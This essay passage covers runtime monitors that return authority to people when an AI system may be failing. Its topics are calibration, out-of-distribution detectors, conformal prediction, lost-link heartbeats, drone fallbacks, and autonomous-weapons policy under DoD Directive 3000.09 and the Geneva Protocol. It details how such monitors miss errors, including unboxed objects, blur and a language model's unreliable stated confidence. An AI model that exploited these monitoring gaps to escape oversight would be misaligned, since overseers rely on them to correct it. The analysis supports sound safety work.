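Different types of sensor are less likely to share a fault, but their disagreements are harder to interpret. Suppose a vision model detects a swimmer in ordinary camera footage, but a thermal camera shows nothing warm. The model may have mistaken a log for a person, or the person may be too cold to stand out from the water. A trigger that treats the missing heat as proof of an error would cause the system to miss the people who most need rescue.

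### Confidence scores and calibration

A model can also get a scene wrong when every sensor is working properly. In a snowstorm, two cameras may both accurately show a snow-covered log, and the vision model may label it a swimmer with a score of 0.95. Comparing the cameras will not reveal the error because their images agree.

The simplest defence is to use the confidence score itself as the measured quantity. This works only if the score corresponds to how often the model is right. A model is *calibrated* if, among all the detections it scores at 0.8, about 80% are correct. The usual measure of miscalibration is the expected calibration error, or ECE. To compute it, engineers sort *N* detections into groups by score, then compare each group's average score with the share of its detections that are correct:

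$$\text{ECE}=\sum_b \frac{n_b}{N}\,\bigl|\text{accuracy}_b-\text{confidence}_b\bigr|$$

Here *n<sub>b</sub>* is the number of detections in group *b*. The invented figures below are for 200 detections by a river drone in clear weather and 200 in snow, with the same scores in both sets.

| Average score of group | Detections | Correct in clear weather | Correct in snow |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 0.95 | 100 | 90 | 60 |
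| 0.75 | 60 | 39 | 30 |
| 0.55 | 40 | 22 | 18 |

In clear weather, the gaps between score and accuracy are 0.05, 0.10 and 0, so the ECE is 0.5 × 0.05 + 0.3 × 0.10 + 0.2 × 0 = 0.055. In snow, the gaps are 0.35, 0.25 and 0.10, which raises the ECE to 0.27.

Suppose the drone tracks by itself only in the highest group and otherwise asks the operator. Of the 100 sightings it tracks without asking, 10 are wrong in clear weather and 40 are wrong in snow, yet the trigger fires no more often in snow. Real scores usually fall somewhat in bad conditions, but may not fall enough. Abraham and colleagues, who designed the river drones' reliability check, warn that a mismatch between training data and current conditions can produce wrong predictions with high confidence.

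Low calibration error isn't enough to make a good trigger either. A model that gives every sighting a score of 0.8 and is right 80% of the time has an ECE of zero, but no threshold on its score can separate the right sightings from the wrong ones.

Engineers can correct a model's confidence scores by comparing them with outcomes on a separate set of examples, but the correction holds only for conditions like those in the examples. Yaniv Ovadia and colleagues reported in 2019 that calibration worsened as they corrupted images more heavily, even for models corrected on clean ones. Averaging the predictions of several separately trained models preserved calibration better than most alternatives.

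### Disagreement among models

Running several models also shows how much their scores differ. If three models each score a possible swimmer at 0.6, the average is 0.6. Scores of 0.95, 0.75 and 0.10 have the same average, but their wide spread suggests that the training data did not determine how to classify such a sighting. A trigger can use the spread as well as the average.

Running five models takes about five times as much computing power as running one, and a small drone may not have it. Abraham and colleagues propose an approximation that needs less computing power. The software repeats the prediction several times with a single model, switching off random parts of it each time, and measures how much the results vary.

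Either way, the method fails when the models share a blind spot, such as snow that was missing from all their training photographs.

A robot's own plans can also disagree with each other. The control software of a robot arm often plans a short series of movements, carries out some of them and plans again, so successive plans overlap. *FailureSpot* (2026) describes a monitor that checks whether the overlapping parts agree and needs no training or labelled examples of failure. It can miss consistent failures, because a robot that keeps reaching for the wrong cup may produce steady plans. *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies* (2026) therefore adds a second AI model that watches video of the robot and assesses whether the task is progressing.

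### Detecting unfamiliar inputs

A monitor can also check whether the input resembles the training data, without using the model's answer. Dario, Chenevier and colleagues (2026), in *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning*, tested this approach on a vision model that finds the runway for a landing aircraft. They used 2,212 synthetic images of 79 runways that were not in the training data. They counted a result as wrong if the model missed the runway, marked something else, or drew a box that matched the runway too poorly. By this strict standard, the model was wrong on 20.2% of the images.

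The researchers tested three monitors. The first checked whether the aircraft's position and angle were within the landing conditions the designers had specified. The second measured four properties of the image, including its brightness and number of edges, and rejected images with values that were rare in the training data. The third compared numbers from the model's final layer with those it had produced for correct detections in training.

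The first three columns of figures are percentages of all images. The last column, calculated from them, is the error rate among the images the monitor let through.

| Monitor | Errors rejected | Errors let through | Correct results rejected | Error rate after monitoring |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| None | 0 | 20.2 | 0 | 20.2% |
| Landing conditions | 4.6 | 15.6 | 15.9 | 19.6% |
| Image properties | 4.1 | 16.1 | 15.0 | 19.9% |
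| Model's final layer | 4.0 | 16.2 | 6.6 | 18.1% |
| All three | 9.7 | 10.5 | 31.1 | 17.7% |

Together, the monitors caught almost half of the errors, but they rejected 41% of all images to do so. Rejecting the same share at random would have caught about 8.2 percentage points of error, compared with the monitors' 9.7. The error rate among the images they accepted was hardly lower than the rate among all images. Dario and colleagues conclude that such monitors reject too many good images for use in safety-critical systems.

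The comparison is a little unfair because the landing-conditions monitor is meant to enforce the designers' limits whether or not the model is right. But a crew would still experience its rejections as false triggers.

The researchers then corrupted the images. Light random noise raised the model's error rate to 31.9%, and the image-properties monitor rejected nearly every image. In the heaviest fog, the monitor rejected about 95% of images, although the model was still right on 71%. Stopping a landing system in thick fog is defensible, but operators may disagree if fog is when they most need it.

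Blur caused the opposite failure. A medium level of "frosted" blur, like a view through frosted glass, nearly doubled the model's error rate to 38.6%. Yet the image-properties monitor rejected 19.4% of these images, barely more than the 19.1% of clean images it rejected, presumably because the blur left the four properties within their usual ranges.

Under heavy noise, the model was wrong on 81.6% of images. The final-layer monitor, which had been the most selective on clean images, caught only about 6% of those errors. Dario and colleagues point out that noise that disrupts the model also disrupts a monitor that depends on it, so they recommend checking the input first.

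A model may handle an unfamiliar scene correctly and fail on a familiar one, so even a perfect detector of unfamiliar scenes would produce both false and missed triggers.

### Objects that get no score

Unfamiliar objects are harder to detect than unfamiliar weather, because an object detector may not mark them at all. In *FindMeIfYouCan*, Montoya, Gomez-Villa and colleagues (2025) measured how often this happens. They trained several detectors, some on everyday photographs and others on driving scenes, then tested them on photographs of objects outside their training categories. They set each monitor's threshold so that 5% of familiar samples raised false alarms.

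At that setting, the monitors missed about 86% of the unknown objects that resembled familiar ones, such as a fox for a detector trained on dogs. For the driving-trained detectors, whose test objects differed most from the training data, monitors that used the model's outputs missed about 97%, and those that used its internal features missed about 91%.

The main reason is that the detector first draws boxes around possible objects, and the monitor then scores each box. An object without a box gets no score, so the monitor cannot reject it. Montoya and colleagues give the example of a picture in which the model overlooks some camels and mistakes something else for a car. The earlier benchmark credited a monitor for rejecting the false car but did not count the missed camels.

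The driving-trained detectors were tested on general photographs rather than obstacles on roads, so these percentages do not predict what a car would miss. A designer could lower the score at which the model draws a box, which would give the monitor more objects to check but probably cause more false alarms. Even so, the result is a serious problem for any trigger that depends on a low score. On the river, the drone would continue its search past a kind of boat it had never seen, without any warning.

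### Conformal prediction

Scores and detectors offer no guarantee of how often they will be wrong. Conformal prediction does, by adding to each prediction a margin based on past errors. Long, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *A Unified Perspective on Conformal Prediction and Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Optimization*, applied it to almost 50,000 recorded vehicle paths from a driving dataset called nuScenes. A simple model received two seconds of a vehicle's movement and predicted its position six seconds later by assuming constant speed and direction. For a 90% guarantee, the procedure is:

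1. Take 1,000 recorded vehicles and predict where each will be.
2. Measure the distance between each prediction and the vehicle's actual position.
3. Sort the 1,000 errors and take the 901st smallest as the margin.
4. Draw a circle of that radius around the prediction for each new vehicle.

The guarantee follows from a counting argument. If the new vehicle comes from the same population as the other 1,000, its error is equally likely to rank anywhere among the 1,001 errors, so the chance that it is among the lowest 901 is 901/1,001, or just over 90%. This holds whatever the quality of the model, but a poor model gets a large circle. In this test, the circle's radius was about 24 metres.

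The guarantee holds on average over possible sets of 1,000 vehicles. In repeated trials, only about 55% of the sets gave a margin that covered 90% of new vehicles. Stricter versions of the method almost always reached 90%, with margins of 26 to 27 metres.

The margin is reliable only if new cases resemble the ones used to calculate it. When Long and colleagues calculated it from vehicles driving straight and applied it to vehicles that were turning, coverage fell from 90% to 66.9%, and none of 1,000 trials reached the target. Moving from Boston to Singapore made almost no difference, because the simple model's errors depended on how vehicles moved rather than on the city. A trigger that suspended the function at the edge of a map would therefore have stopped it where the margin still worked and missed the failure on turns.

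A correction is possible if engineers can limit in advance how much worse the errors may become. Let *q* be a margin that covers at least 90% of cases in the old conditions. If the change in conditions adds no more than *η* metres to any error, then

$$P(\text{error in new conditions}\le q+\eta)\ge 0.9$$

A more flexible version also allows a small share of errors to change by any amount. Such corrections restored coverage of turning vehicles to about 90–97%, but increased the radius from 20 metres to 30–37 metres. A car that had to stay at least 30 metres from every other vehicle at a junction could hardly move.

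The correction also depends on choosing *η* correctly. In a separate test with corrupted photographs, coverage without a correction fell from 87% under light noise to 50% under the heaviest. Corrected methods did better but also got worse as corruption increased, because an allowance for mild corruption does not cover severe corruption.

*Benchmarking uncertainty quantification for engineering regression under graded distribution shift* (2026) compared methods on seven engineering datasets. Conformal methods covered at least 94.6% of cases on familiar data, but coverage fell under mild shift and collapsed under severe shift. None of the methods that answered every case kept its promised coverage at the hardest level. *Conformal Prediction Adaptive to Unknown Subpopulation Shifts* (2025) had more success with a narrower problem, in which the test data mixed 26 known types in unknown proportions.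 Its corrected methods kept their coverage in every mixture, while the standard one failed in some. A drone could use such a method if it had examples of rain, fog and glare but did not know how often it would meet each. The method would not protect it in snow if none of the examples included snow.

The 24-metre margin cannot serve as a trigger by itself, because the circle is the same size for every vehicle and so does not show which prediction is likely to be wrong. For classification, the procedure gives a set of possible labels instead, and the size of the set varies. A drone could track by itself when the set contains only "swimmer" and ask the operator when it contains both "swimmer" and "log".

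### Alarms on a robot arm

Robotics researchers use conformal prediction more directly, to choose the threshold for an alarm. A monitor gives the robot a failure score at each moment. The researchers set the threshold using scores from successful runs, so the alarm goes off when the score is higher than those runs would normally produce at that point in the task.

In *SAFECAST*, Rajaprakash, Prajapati and colleagues (2026) tested such alarms on robot arms whose software turns camera images and written instructions into movements. Because they expected a threshold set on ordinary runs to be unreliable once the surroundings changed, they also trained and calibrated the monitor on runs with deliberate changes, such as extra objects on the table or reworded instructions. The tests on a physical arm included new objects, new tasks, clutter and different lighting.

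The researchers averaged the F1 score over nine alarm settings. This score runs from 0 to 1 and combines the share of alarms that are genuine with the share of failures that the alarm detects. The altered runs raised the score from 0.41 to 0.54 for one version of the control software and from 0.75 to 0.81 for another.

An alarm that went off on every run would have had F1 scores of 0.73 and 0.77 for the two versions, because more than half of the runs failed. The improved monitor beat this constant alarm for only one version. F1 overstates how useful a constant alarm is, since the alarm would also stop every successful run. Even so, the comparison makes it hard to call the first monitor reliable, and a designer who looked only at the improvement would miss this.

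A practical lesson from Rajaprakash and colleagues is that engineers can vary the lighting, objects and instructions in runs before deployment, and include those runs when they set the threshold. This works to the extent that the engineers can predict the changes the robot will meet.

### What no detector can do

Better engineering will not remove that condition. A detector of unfamiliar inputs learns from familiar examples alone, yet it has to perform well on both kinds. If *u* is the share of unfamiliar inputs during use, its overall error rate is

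$$R=(1-u)\,R_{\text{familiar}}+u\,R_{\text{unfamiliar}}$$

where the first rate is the share of familiar inputs that it rejects and the second is the share of unfamiliar inputs that it accepts. The training data provide an estimate of the first rate but no information about the second.

Suppose a detector measures only brightness, and its training images have values of 40.1, 40.3 and 40.7. A new image has a value of 40.5. It could be a familiar image whose value is missing from the training set, as any value between 40 and 41 might be, or it may come from an unfamiliar condition. Both possibilities fit the training data equally well. More images would narrow the gaps between the known values, but no finite number of images would close them.

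*On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection* (Fang, Li and Liu, 2024) proves several impossibility theorems about learning to detect unfamiliar inputs, but notes that some of their conditions may not hold in practice. *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection* (Garov and Chaudhuri, 2025) proves that no single method can learn to separate familiar from unfamiliar inputs in every case, even among cases where the two never overlap, however many familiar examples it collects.

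The theorem rules out a detector that works for every kind of unfamiliar input, but not one for a more restricted problem. Suppose that every unfamiliar input lies more than some fixed distance *τ* from every familiar one. A detector that accepts only inputs within *τ* of a training example will then reject every unfamiliar input. It will also reject some familiar inputs because no training example is close enough, but their share shrinks towards zero as the training set grows. Garov and Chaudhuri prove that if the familiar inputs also occupy a region of limited size, engineers can calculate in advance how many examples will be enough.

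That number may still be far too large to collect. Dividing the range of each image property into ten steps gives 10,000 combinations for four properties and 10<sup>20</sup> for 20. Engineers therefore look for a few measurements that separate the conditions they care about, but a short list can leave out the property that matters, as the frosted blur showed.

Nobody can therefore honestly certify that the river drone will notice every scene it was not trained for. Its designers could support a narrower claim by limiting flights to daylight and a certain stretch of river, listing hazards such as snow, smoke and glare, and recording enough flights in each to measure how often the trigger misses it. The figures would apply only to those hazards on that stretch of river. For anything else, the drone depends on its fixed limits and on people. The claim would not cover an adversary who can manipulate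 the drone's confidence scores.

### Can a language model's confidence serve as a trigger?

A software agent built on a language model could ask a person for help whenever its confidence is low. It could measure confidence by directly reading the probability that the model assigns to each possible answer, or by using a statement in the model's reply, such as "I am 90% sure". The statement is just more text from the model, and it need not match the probabilities or how often the model is actually right.

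Long and colleagues tested the first measure on about 14,000 multiple-choice questions with four options each. Their model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, is small and well behind the best models of 2026, and it chose the right answer 71.7% of the time. When conformal prediction was used to return a set of answers instead of one, the set included the right answer 90% of the time. The sets averaged 1.76 answers and could hold at most four, so an agent that asked for help whenever a set held more than one answer would have to ask on at least a quarter of the questions.

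The raw probabilities were much less dependable. In 16% of the trials, adding 0.003 to the threshold made the procedure accept all four answers to every question. This can happen only if, on about a tenth of the questions used to set the threshold, the model gave the right answer a probability below 0.3% and the wrong answers a combined probability above 99.7%. A trigger that fired below 90% confidence would have missed many of these errors, and one that fired below 99% might not have done much better.

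The threshold and test questions came from the same collection, so even the 90% coverage may not carry over to an agent's real work. The experiment also provides no evidence that confidence stated in words is any better. Designers would have to compare such statements with outcomes on the agent's own tasks before using them in a trigger, and again when the tasks or the model change. Without that comparison, designers can reasonably let low stated confidence suspend a permission, but high stated confidence is no reason to keep the permission when another monitor has fired.

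## What can a system conclude from a lost or degraded link?

A lost link is a reason to return authority to a person, but it also prevents the machine from doing so. When the imaginary reconnaissance drone stops receiving heartbeats, it cannot request the officer's decision on whether to keep following the vehicle, because the request would travel over the same radio. Somebody therefore has to authorise the fallback before take-off and specify which permissions remain valid without contact, for how long and over what area.

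The officer who gives that authorisation is guessing at circumstances that nobody has seen yet, and no later order can correct the guess while the link is down. If headquarters calls off the mission a minute after the radio fails, the drone will not receive the message, so any fallback that continues the task relies on the last order still being right. Waiting for the link to recover may help. In the formula that Scerri and colleagues used for waiting on a person's answer, *P(t)* would then depend mainly on how soon the radio comes back, which someone also has to estimate in advance.

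### Counting missed heartbeats

Suppose that the ground station sends one heartbeat a second and that the radio loses 10% of them at random. A trigger that fires after *n* misses in a row will sometimes fire on a working link. If *p* is the chance of losing one heartbeat, the expected number of such firings per hour is

$$3{,}600\,(1-p)\,p^n$$

The factor 1 − *p* ensures that each run of losses counts only once. A three-miss rule fires by chance about 3.2 times an hour, and a six-miss rule about 0.003 times an hour, or once in 13 days of continuous flight. The six-miss rule takes three seconds longer to fire, and a drone flying at 20 metres a second travels 60 metres in that time.

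That looks like a bargain, but radio losses tend to come in bursts, just as sensor errors do. Suppose that the average loss is still 10%, but that after one missed heartbeat the next one also fails to arrive 70% of the time. The chance firings per hour become:

| Rule | Independent losses | Losses in bursts |
|---|---:|---:|
| 3 misses | 3.2 | 53 |
| 6 misses | 0.003 | 18 |
| 30 misses | practically none | 0.003 |

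When losses come in bursts, the drone must wait for 30 misses to get the reliability that six seemed to offer, and it flies 600 metres before the trigger fires. An engineer who measures only a link's average loss can't tell which column applies.

Whether those 18 firings an hour are false triggers depends on what the trigger is meant to detect. If it is meant to detect that no officer can currently correct the target list, a six-second gap counts, and the drone should stop nominating targets. If it is meant to detect permanent loss of the link, nearly all of the firings are false, and a drone that turned for home each time would never finish a mission. So it makes sense to give each permission its own timeout. The drone might lose permission to nominate targets after three misses, with little harm to the mission, and leave its route only after a minute or more.

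### Dead or only slow

A timeout cannot distinguish a dead link from a slow one with certainty unless the link has a guaranteed maximum delay. When a drone's timeout expires, the missing heartbeat signal might arrive a moment later or never. If the maximum delay were guaranteed, any longer silence would prove a failure. Engineers can sometimes give such a guarantee for a cable inside an aircraft, but they can hardly do so for a radio in hilly country.

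Computer scientists met this difficulty in networks of computers that must agree on something even though some of them may crash. In 1985 Michael Fischer, Nancy Lynch and Michael Paterson proved that if messages can take arbitrarily long, no deterministic procedure can guarantee agreement, even if at most one computer crashes. The others can never be sure whether a computer that hasn't answered has crashed or is about to answer.

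In *Unreliable Failure Detectors for Reliable Distributed Systems* (1996), Tushar Chandra and Sam Toueg asked how good a crash detector has to be to be useful. They graded detectors on *completeness*, which requires the detector to eventually suspect every crashed computer, and *accuracy*, which limits its suspicion of computers that still work. A detector can be complete simply by suspecting every computer, or accurate by suspecting none. They showed that the computers can reach agreement even if the detector never stops making mistakes, as long as most of the computers keep working, crashed ones eventually come under permanent suspicion, and from some moment on there is at least one working computer that none of the others suspects.

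A simple way to build such a detector is to lengthen the timeout each time a late message shows that a suspicion was wrong. If delays have an upper limit, even an unknown one, the timeout eventually exceeds it and the mistakes stop. However, there is no known limit on how long this takes, and a drone's battery may run out first. The theory also assumes that computers can fail but messages always arrive eventually, whereas with a drone the link is usually what fails.

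A mistake by the detector, such as a false report of failure, can delay the agreement procedure but can never make two computers settle on different answers. A drone designer can aim for the same property by choosing a response to silence that does no harm if the link turns out to be fine. Suspending nominations comes close to meeting that standard, but flying home would do harm if it meant abandoning a swimmer.

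### Links that look healthy

Delay is harder to notice than silence. If every message takes four seconds to cross the link, heartbeats still arrive once a second and the counter records no misses. But the officer sees the vehicle where it was four seconds ago, and a correction takes another four seconds to reach the drone. A vehicle moving at 15 metres a second travels 120 metres in those eight seconds. The delay can also grow gradually. If each heartbeat takes a tenth of a second longer than the one before, they arrive 1.1 seconds apart, which no missed-heartbeat rule would catch, and after a minute they are about six seconds late. A cumulative sum detects this kind of slow drift better than a threshold does.

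Timestamps show the delay directly, but only if the clocks at both ends agree. Many drones set their clocks by satellite, so interference that blocks satellite signals may eventually make the timestamps inaccurate. The drone can avoid depending on matched clocks by sending the ground station a random number and measuring how long it takes to come back. The reply can't be older than that round trip, whatever the ground station's clock shows.

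A heartbeat counter also does not detect one-way loss. The drone may receive every heartbeat while none of its own messages reach the ground station, so it keeps adding vehicles to a list that nobody receives. To detect this, the ground station can include in each heartbeat the number of the last message it received from the drone. The three-miss rule then fires by chance more often, because both directions have to work. With 10% independent loss each way, an exchange fails 19% of the time and the rule fires 20 times an hour instead of 3.2.

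Neither end of an unreliable link can be sure what the other has received. If an officer revokes a drone's permission to nominate targets and no confirmation comes back, either the order or the confirmation may have been lost. Confirming the confirmation only moves the doubt to the last message sent, which is known as the two generals' problem. Giving the permission an expiry time avoids much of this problem. If the permission lasts 30 seconds from the last renewal, an officer who stops renewing it knows that it will have lapsed 30 seconds later, allowing for clock error, even if the drone never transmits again.

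Commands need expiry times because old orders can arrive after an outage ends. If an operator sends "turn five degrees left" five times during an outage because nothing seems to happen, a drone that later receives all five at once may turn 25 degrees. But a late order to stop is usually still worth obeying, so stop commands need different rules from steering commands. Romaniak and Levus (2026), in *Adaptive software architecture for managing autonomous robotic logistics in contested environments*, combine timestamps with guaranteed delivery for critical commands. Guaranteed delivery alone does not ensure that an order arrives while it still makes sense.

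A link can also carry heartbeats, which are tiny, and still be too weak for the person to use. In one condition that Romaniak and Levus simulated, the channel carried 1 megabit a second and the ordinary video stream needed 8 megabits. Heartbeats could cross that channel while the picture froze. An officer who can't see the vehicle can't judge whether it belongs on the list, so the trigger ought to measure whether the person has a usable picture.

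### Responding before the link fails

Lorries or cars in a platoon, each automatically following the one ahead, depend on radio far more than the drone does. The gaps can be as short as 5 metres, which a vehicle at 90 kilometres an hour covers in a fifth of a second. Hasan, Girs and Uhlemann (2023) point out in *Characterization of Transient Communication Outages into States to Enable Autonomous Fault Tolerance* that outages are usually brief, so declaring a link failed can be premature. They criticise earlier schemes for treating communication as either present or absent.

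Their alternative is to grade each vehicle's link as good, fair or poor. As the grade falls, the vehicle widens its gap or switches to a controller better suited to the link. The tightest formation needs regular messages from both the leader and the vehicle in front. A looser one, in which the gap grows with speed, needs messages only from the vehicle in front. Ordinary adaptive cruise control uses radar or lidar and needs no messages. Each vehicle makes the change by itself, which suits those at the back because they are farthest from the leader.

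Hasan and colleagues insist that emergency braking must work from all of these states. An animal may run into the road when the link is already poor, and a braking procedure that relied on a message from the leader would then fail. They report that the platoon stayed safe in simulations as connectivity changed. But the platoon's task is easier than the drone's, because widening the gap is nearly always safe and only reduces fuel efficiency somewhat.

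### Continue, hold, return, land or deactivate

A drone has no equally harmless option. Each of the usual fallbacks relies on something that may fail together with the link.

| Fallback | Position | Fuel or battery | Surroundings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Continue | Accurate enough to follow the route | Enough for the whole mission | Nothing important has changed since the last order |
| Hold | Accurate enough not to drift | Enough to wait and still get home | Safe to stay in |
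| Return | Accurate enough to find home | Enough for the trip in any likely wind | A clear way back, and a home that is still there |
| Land | Height above the ground | Very little | Level ground with no people on it and no enemy near |
| Deactivate | None | None | Nobody underneath |

Returning is probably the safest of these for a camera drone over a river, but a drone launched from a ship may fly back to empty water, and one launched by soldiers may lead the enemy to them. A drone may also miss its return point, because jamming that cuts the radio can block satellite positioning too. If it then relies on a compass that is off by two degrees, it will be more than 400 metres off course after 12 kilometres.

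Holding gives the link time to recover, but an aircraft uses fuel as it circles. If it has enough fuel for *e* seconds, is *D* metres from home, flies at *v* metres a second over the ground and must keep a reserve of *r* seconds, the longest it can wait is

$$t_{\text{hold}}=e-\frac{D}{v}-r$$

The drone has 25 minutes of battery and must keep five in reserve. Flying 12 kilometres home at 20 metres a second takes ten minutes, so it can circle for another ten. A headwind of 8 metres a second on the way home cuts that to a little over three. The drone therefore needs to recalculate when to turn back as it waits, because a fixed "hold for ten minutes, then return" rule could drain the battery before it gets home.

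Stopping may be the worst choice for a ground robot on a battlefield, even though it can stop without falling and uses little energy while it waits. Romaniak and Levus, of Lviv Polytechnic in Ukraine, designed their system for robots that deliver ammunition and evacuate casualties, and they want to keep a robot from stalling in an exposed position.

Deactivation requires the fewest assumptions about the machine's condition but the most about what is below it, because a drone deactivated in flight will crash. For a weapon, deactivation may mean disarming the warhead and letting the rest fly on, which prevents an unintended explosion but can leave explosives on the ground for someone to find.

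### What a degraded-link experiment measured

Romaniak and Levus compared an adaptive control system with a conventional one in a simulator. The adaptive system sends only the important parts of the video, stores commands on the robot to cover short gaps in the link, and changes the robot's autonomy as the link gets worse. The degraded channel had a 2-second delay. The worst conditions imitated jamming, with interruptions of 5 to 10 seconds and random losses of up to 30%.

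| Simulated link | Measure | Conventional | Adaptive |
|---|---|---:|---:|
| Stable | Command delay | 120 ms | 150 ms |
| Degraded | Command delay | over 2,000 ms | 800 ms |
| Degraded | Video data per second | 8.0 Mbit | 0.4 Mbit |
| Intermittent or jammed | Commands lost or expired | 45% | 8% |
| Intermittent or jammed | Recovery time | 3–5 s | under 1 s |

The saving in video data is easy to believe, but the comparison exaggerates it because the conventional system kept sending eight times as much as the channel could carry. An operator's command can hardly take effect in 0.8 seconds when the channel takes 2 seconds to deliver it, so the reported command delay may partly count movements the robot made from stored commands or by itself. The recovery times may not be comparable either, because they cover a full reconnection for the conventional system but only a "smooth mode transition"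 for the adaptive one, which could mean that the robot had started driving itself while the operator was still cut off.

Romaniak and Levus call their results point estimates for the cases they tried, and they acknowledge that the simulator does not model bursts of losses. In the example above, bursts made the six-miss rule fire by chance several thousand times as often, so the drop from 45% to 8% may not hold on a real radio. None of the measurements shows whether the robot reached its destination or hit anything while it was on its own, which is what a designer choosing a fallback most needs to know.

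### More autonomy when the link fails

In that experiment the robot had the most autonomy when the link was worst. A person drove it while the link was stable. As the signal weakened, the robot began to help with stability and obstacles, and once the link was cut it followed a planned path or stopped safely by itself. A suspension trigger usually removes permissions, but here losing the link added them. A robot carrying ammunition along a planned route would gain permission to drive itself, while an armed drone may gain permission to complete an attack.

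Drones that can complete an attack on their own are already in use in the war between Russia and Ukraine. Transformer's *What you need to know about autonomous weapons*, an explainer from March 2026, describes Ukraine's Bumblebee, supplied by companies led by the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt. After a person selects the target, the drone can carry out the rest of the attack without help, including the final strike. The software has to be on board, since a weapon that relied on a distant data centre would stop working if somebody cut the connection.

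The military case for continuing without a link is strong in the last seconds of an attack. A drone diving at a vehicle is low, close to the enemy's transmitters and likely to lose its signal. If it broke off every time it lost the link, jamming would be a complete defence. Romaniak and Levus rate fibre-optic cable, which some drones unreel behind them, as the most reliable protection against jamming, but it limits where the drone can go and keeps its operators near the front line.

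Some officers would allow more autonomy for the sake of speed. According to NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, a Bloomberg report from June 2026, new US targeting doctrine holds that the pace of future war "may require the joint force to adopt completely autonomous systems". The doctrine also warns of "serious moral and legal dilemmas", and a Pentagon official told Bloomberg that the department's AI does not select or strike targets autonomously. The argument about speed would apply even if the radio worked perfectly, so it gives no special reason to add permissions when a link fails.

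One objection to this design is that the machine gains authority just when its information is likely to be at its worst and nobody can correct it. It may also lose access to its more capable software. Transformer describes drones that run a small vision model on a cheap on-board computer and everything else in the cloud, so a cut link would leave the weaker model in control. It reports that such weapons are still less accurate than skilled humans. Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, has said that "frontier AI systems are simply not reliable enough to power fully autonomous weapons". He was talking about large general-purpose models, but a narrow model that only has to keep a chosen tank in the middle of the picture has a much easier task.

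The strength of the objection depends on what the machine may do alone and for how long. Five seconds after an operator picks out a tank, the scene has probably changed very little, but after ten minutes the tank may be parked beside a school, or its crew may have surrendered. If a drone searches for a new target, no person has chosen that target. It seems reasonable to let a disconnected weapon finish an attack if it is limited to a few seconds and a small area, but much harder to defend letting it choose what to attack.

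### The lost-communications clause

The United States adopted almost this rule in 2012, in Directive 3000.09, the Department of Defense's policy on autonomy in weapons. Lawfare, a publication on law and national security, reproduces the clause, which covered semi-autonomous weapon systems "onboard or integrated with unmanned platforms". If the link failed or became unreliable, such a weapon was not to "autonomously select and engage individual targets or specific target groups" unless an authorised person had already chosen them.

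A semi-autonomous weapon engages only targets a person has selected. The clause therefore prevented an uncrewed semi-autonomous weapon from becoming autonomous when its radio failed. It did not require the weapon to stop, hold or return, so a drone like the Bumblebee could have completed its strike on a target a person had already selected. But the selection had to be specific. The directive's current definitions accept a particular formation of tanks as a target group, but not every tank of a given model.

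A weapon that cannot choose its own targets complies with the clause whether its radio is dead, slow or working, so it does not need to detect a lost link. Chandra and Toueg's procedure similarly stays safe when its detector is wrong. Detection matters only for a weapon that also has an autonomous mode, because someone has to make sure that a lost link never switches that mode on.

The Department of Defense made the clause one of the conditions for ordinary approval, not an absolute ban. A drone built to choose targets after losing contact would instead have needed a review by senior officials. The clause did not cover weapons approved as autonomous, which can select targets without an operator.

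The current version, the Department of Defense's *DoD Directive 3000.09 Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), omits the clause, which gave engineers an explicit instruction about lost communications. The practical change may be smaller than it looks, because the definition of a semi-autonomous weapon still requires an operator to select the targets, and a weapon with any autonomous mode generally needs senior review.

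A broader rule now covers some cases of a lost link. A weapon that cannot complete an engagement within the time, area and other limits its commander intended must end the engagement or get further input from an operator. If its radio is dead, it can only end the engagement. Scharre (2023), who led the group that drafted the 2012 directive, concludes in *DoD Autonomous Weapons Policy* that the department can't field autonomous weapons "unbounded in time and geography". But the rule applies only when a weapon cannot keep within its limits, so one that has lost its link may continue while it is still within them.

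Another change makes the link more important. Scharre notes that the 2012 text exempted certain supervised defensive weapons from senior review only if people were stationed with them, where they could shut down a malfunctioning weapon by hand. The 2023 text drops that condition and allows supervision over a network. It still defines a supervised weapon as one whose operators can stop an engagement even when the weapon fails, and it lists "communications degradation" among the causes of failure. But it gives no method for stopping a distant weapon when the link fails.

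The directive also states that reducing failures to an acceptable level does not mean "never engaging targets". Human Rights Watch (2023) replies that never engaging may be the right rule for a weapon that operates without meaningful human control. A weapon that selects its own targets after losing contact reasonably fits that description. The directive does not apply to unarmed platforms, so the hypothetical reconnaissance drone could keep nominating targets after losing contact without breaching it.

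The directive may soon change again. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), issued in June, ordered an update within 90 days and a review every year. The 90-day deadline passed by the end of September, but as of early October 2026 there was no public report of a new version.

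## What does the law require in case of doubt, and can a machine detect the doubt?

The law of war has contained a suspension trigger since 1977, when states adopted Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions. Under Article 57(2)(b), attackers must cancel or suspend an attack if it "becomes apparent" that the target is not military or has special protection, as a hospital does. They must also do so if they can expect the attack to cause civilian harm that is excessive compared with the military advantage they anticipate.

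Article 50(1) requires attackers to treat a person as a civilian if they doubt whether that person is one. If they doubt whether the enemy is using a house, a school or another normally civilian object for military purposes, Article 52(3) requires them to presume that it isn't.

These rules contain no number that a designer could use as a threshold. Hardly anyone reads "doubt" as any doubt at all, since that would forbid nearly every attack. Charles Trumbull, a former State Department lawyer, explains in the Lieber Institute's *Addressing Uncertainty in the Use of Autonomous Weapons Systems* (2025) that the law expects attackers to make reasonable assessments in good faith from the information they have or ought to have, which may be incomplete or wrong. When Britain joined the Protocol, it declared that the presumption about persons applied only when "substantial doubt" remained after such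 an assessment.

Suppose a weapon may attack anything its vision model scores at 0.95 or higher, and the scores match how often the model is right. The model will misidentify one in twenty of the targets it scores at exactly 0.95. Somebody has to decide whether that is substantial doubt, and the answer probably differs between a vehicle alone in a desert and a van in a town.

More than 170 states have joined the Protocol, but the United States and Türkiye have not. Trumbull notes that the United States accepts two of its principles as binding custom: distinction, which allows attacks only on fighters and military objects, and proportionality, which forbids excessive harm to civilians. The presumptions have been more contentious. In its Law of War Manual, the Pentagon used to deny that customary law contained any presumption of civilian status. Since revising the manual in July 2023, it has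 told commanders to presume that people and objects are protected unless the available information indicates that they are military objectives. This is close to the Protocol's rule and, like it, does not specify how strong the evidence must be.

### Apparent to whom?

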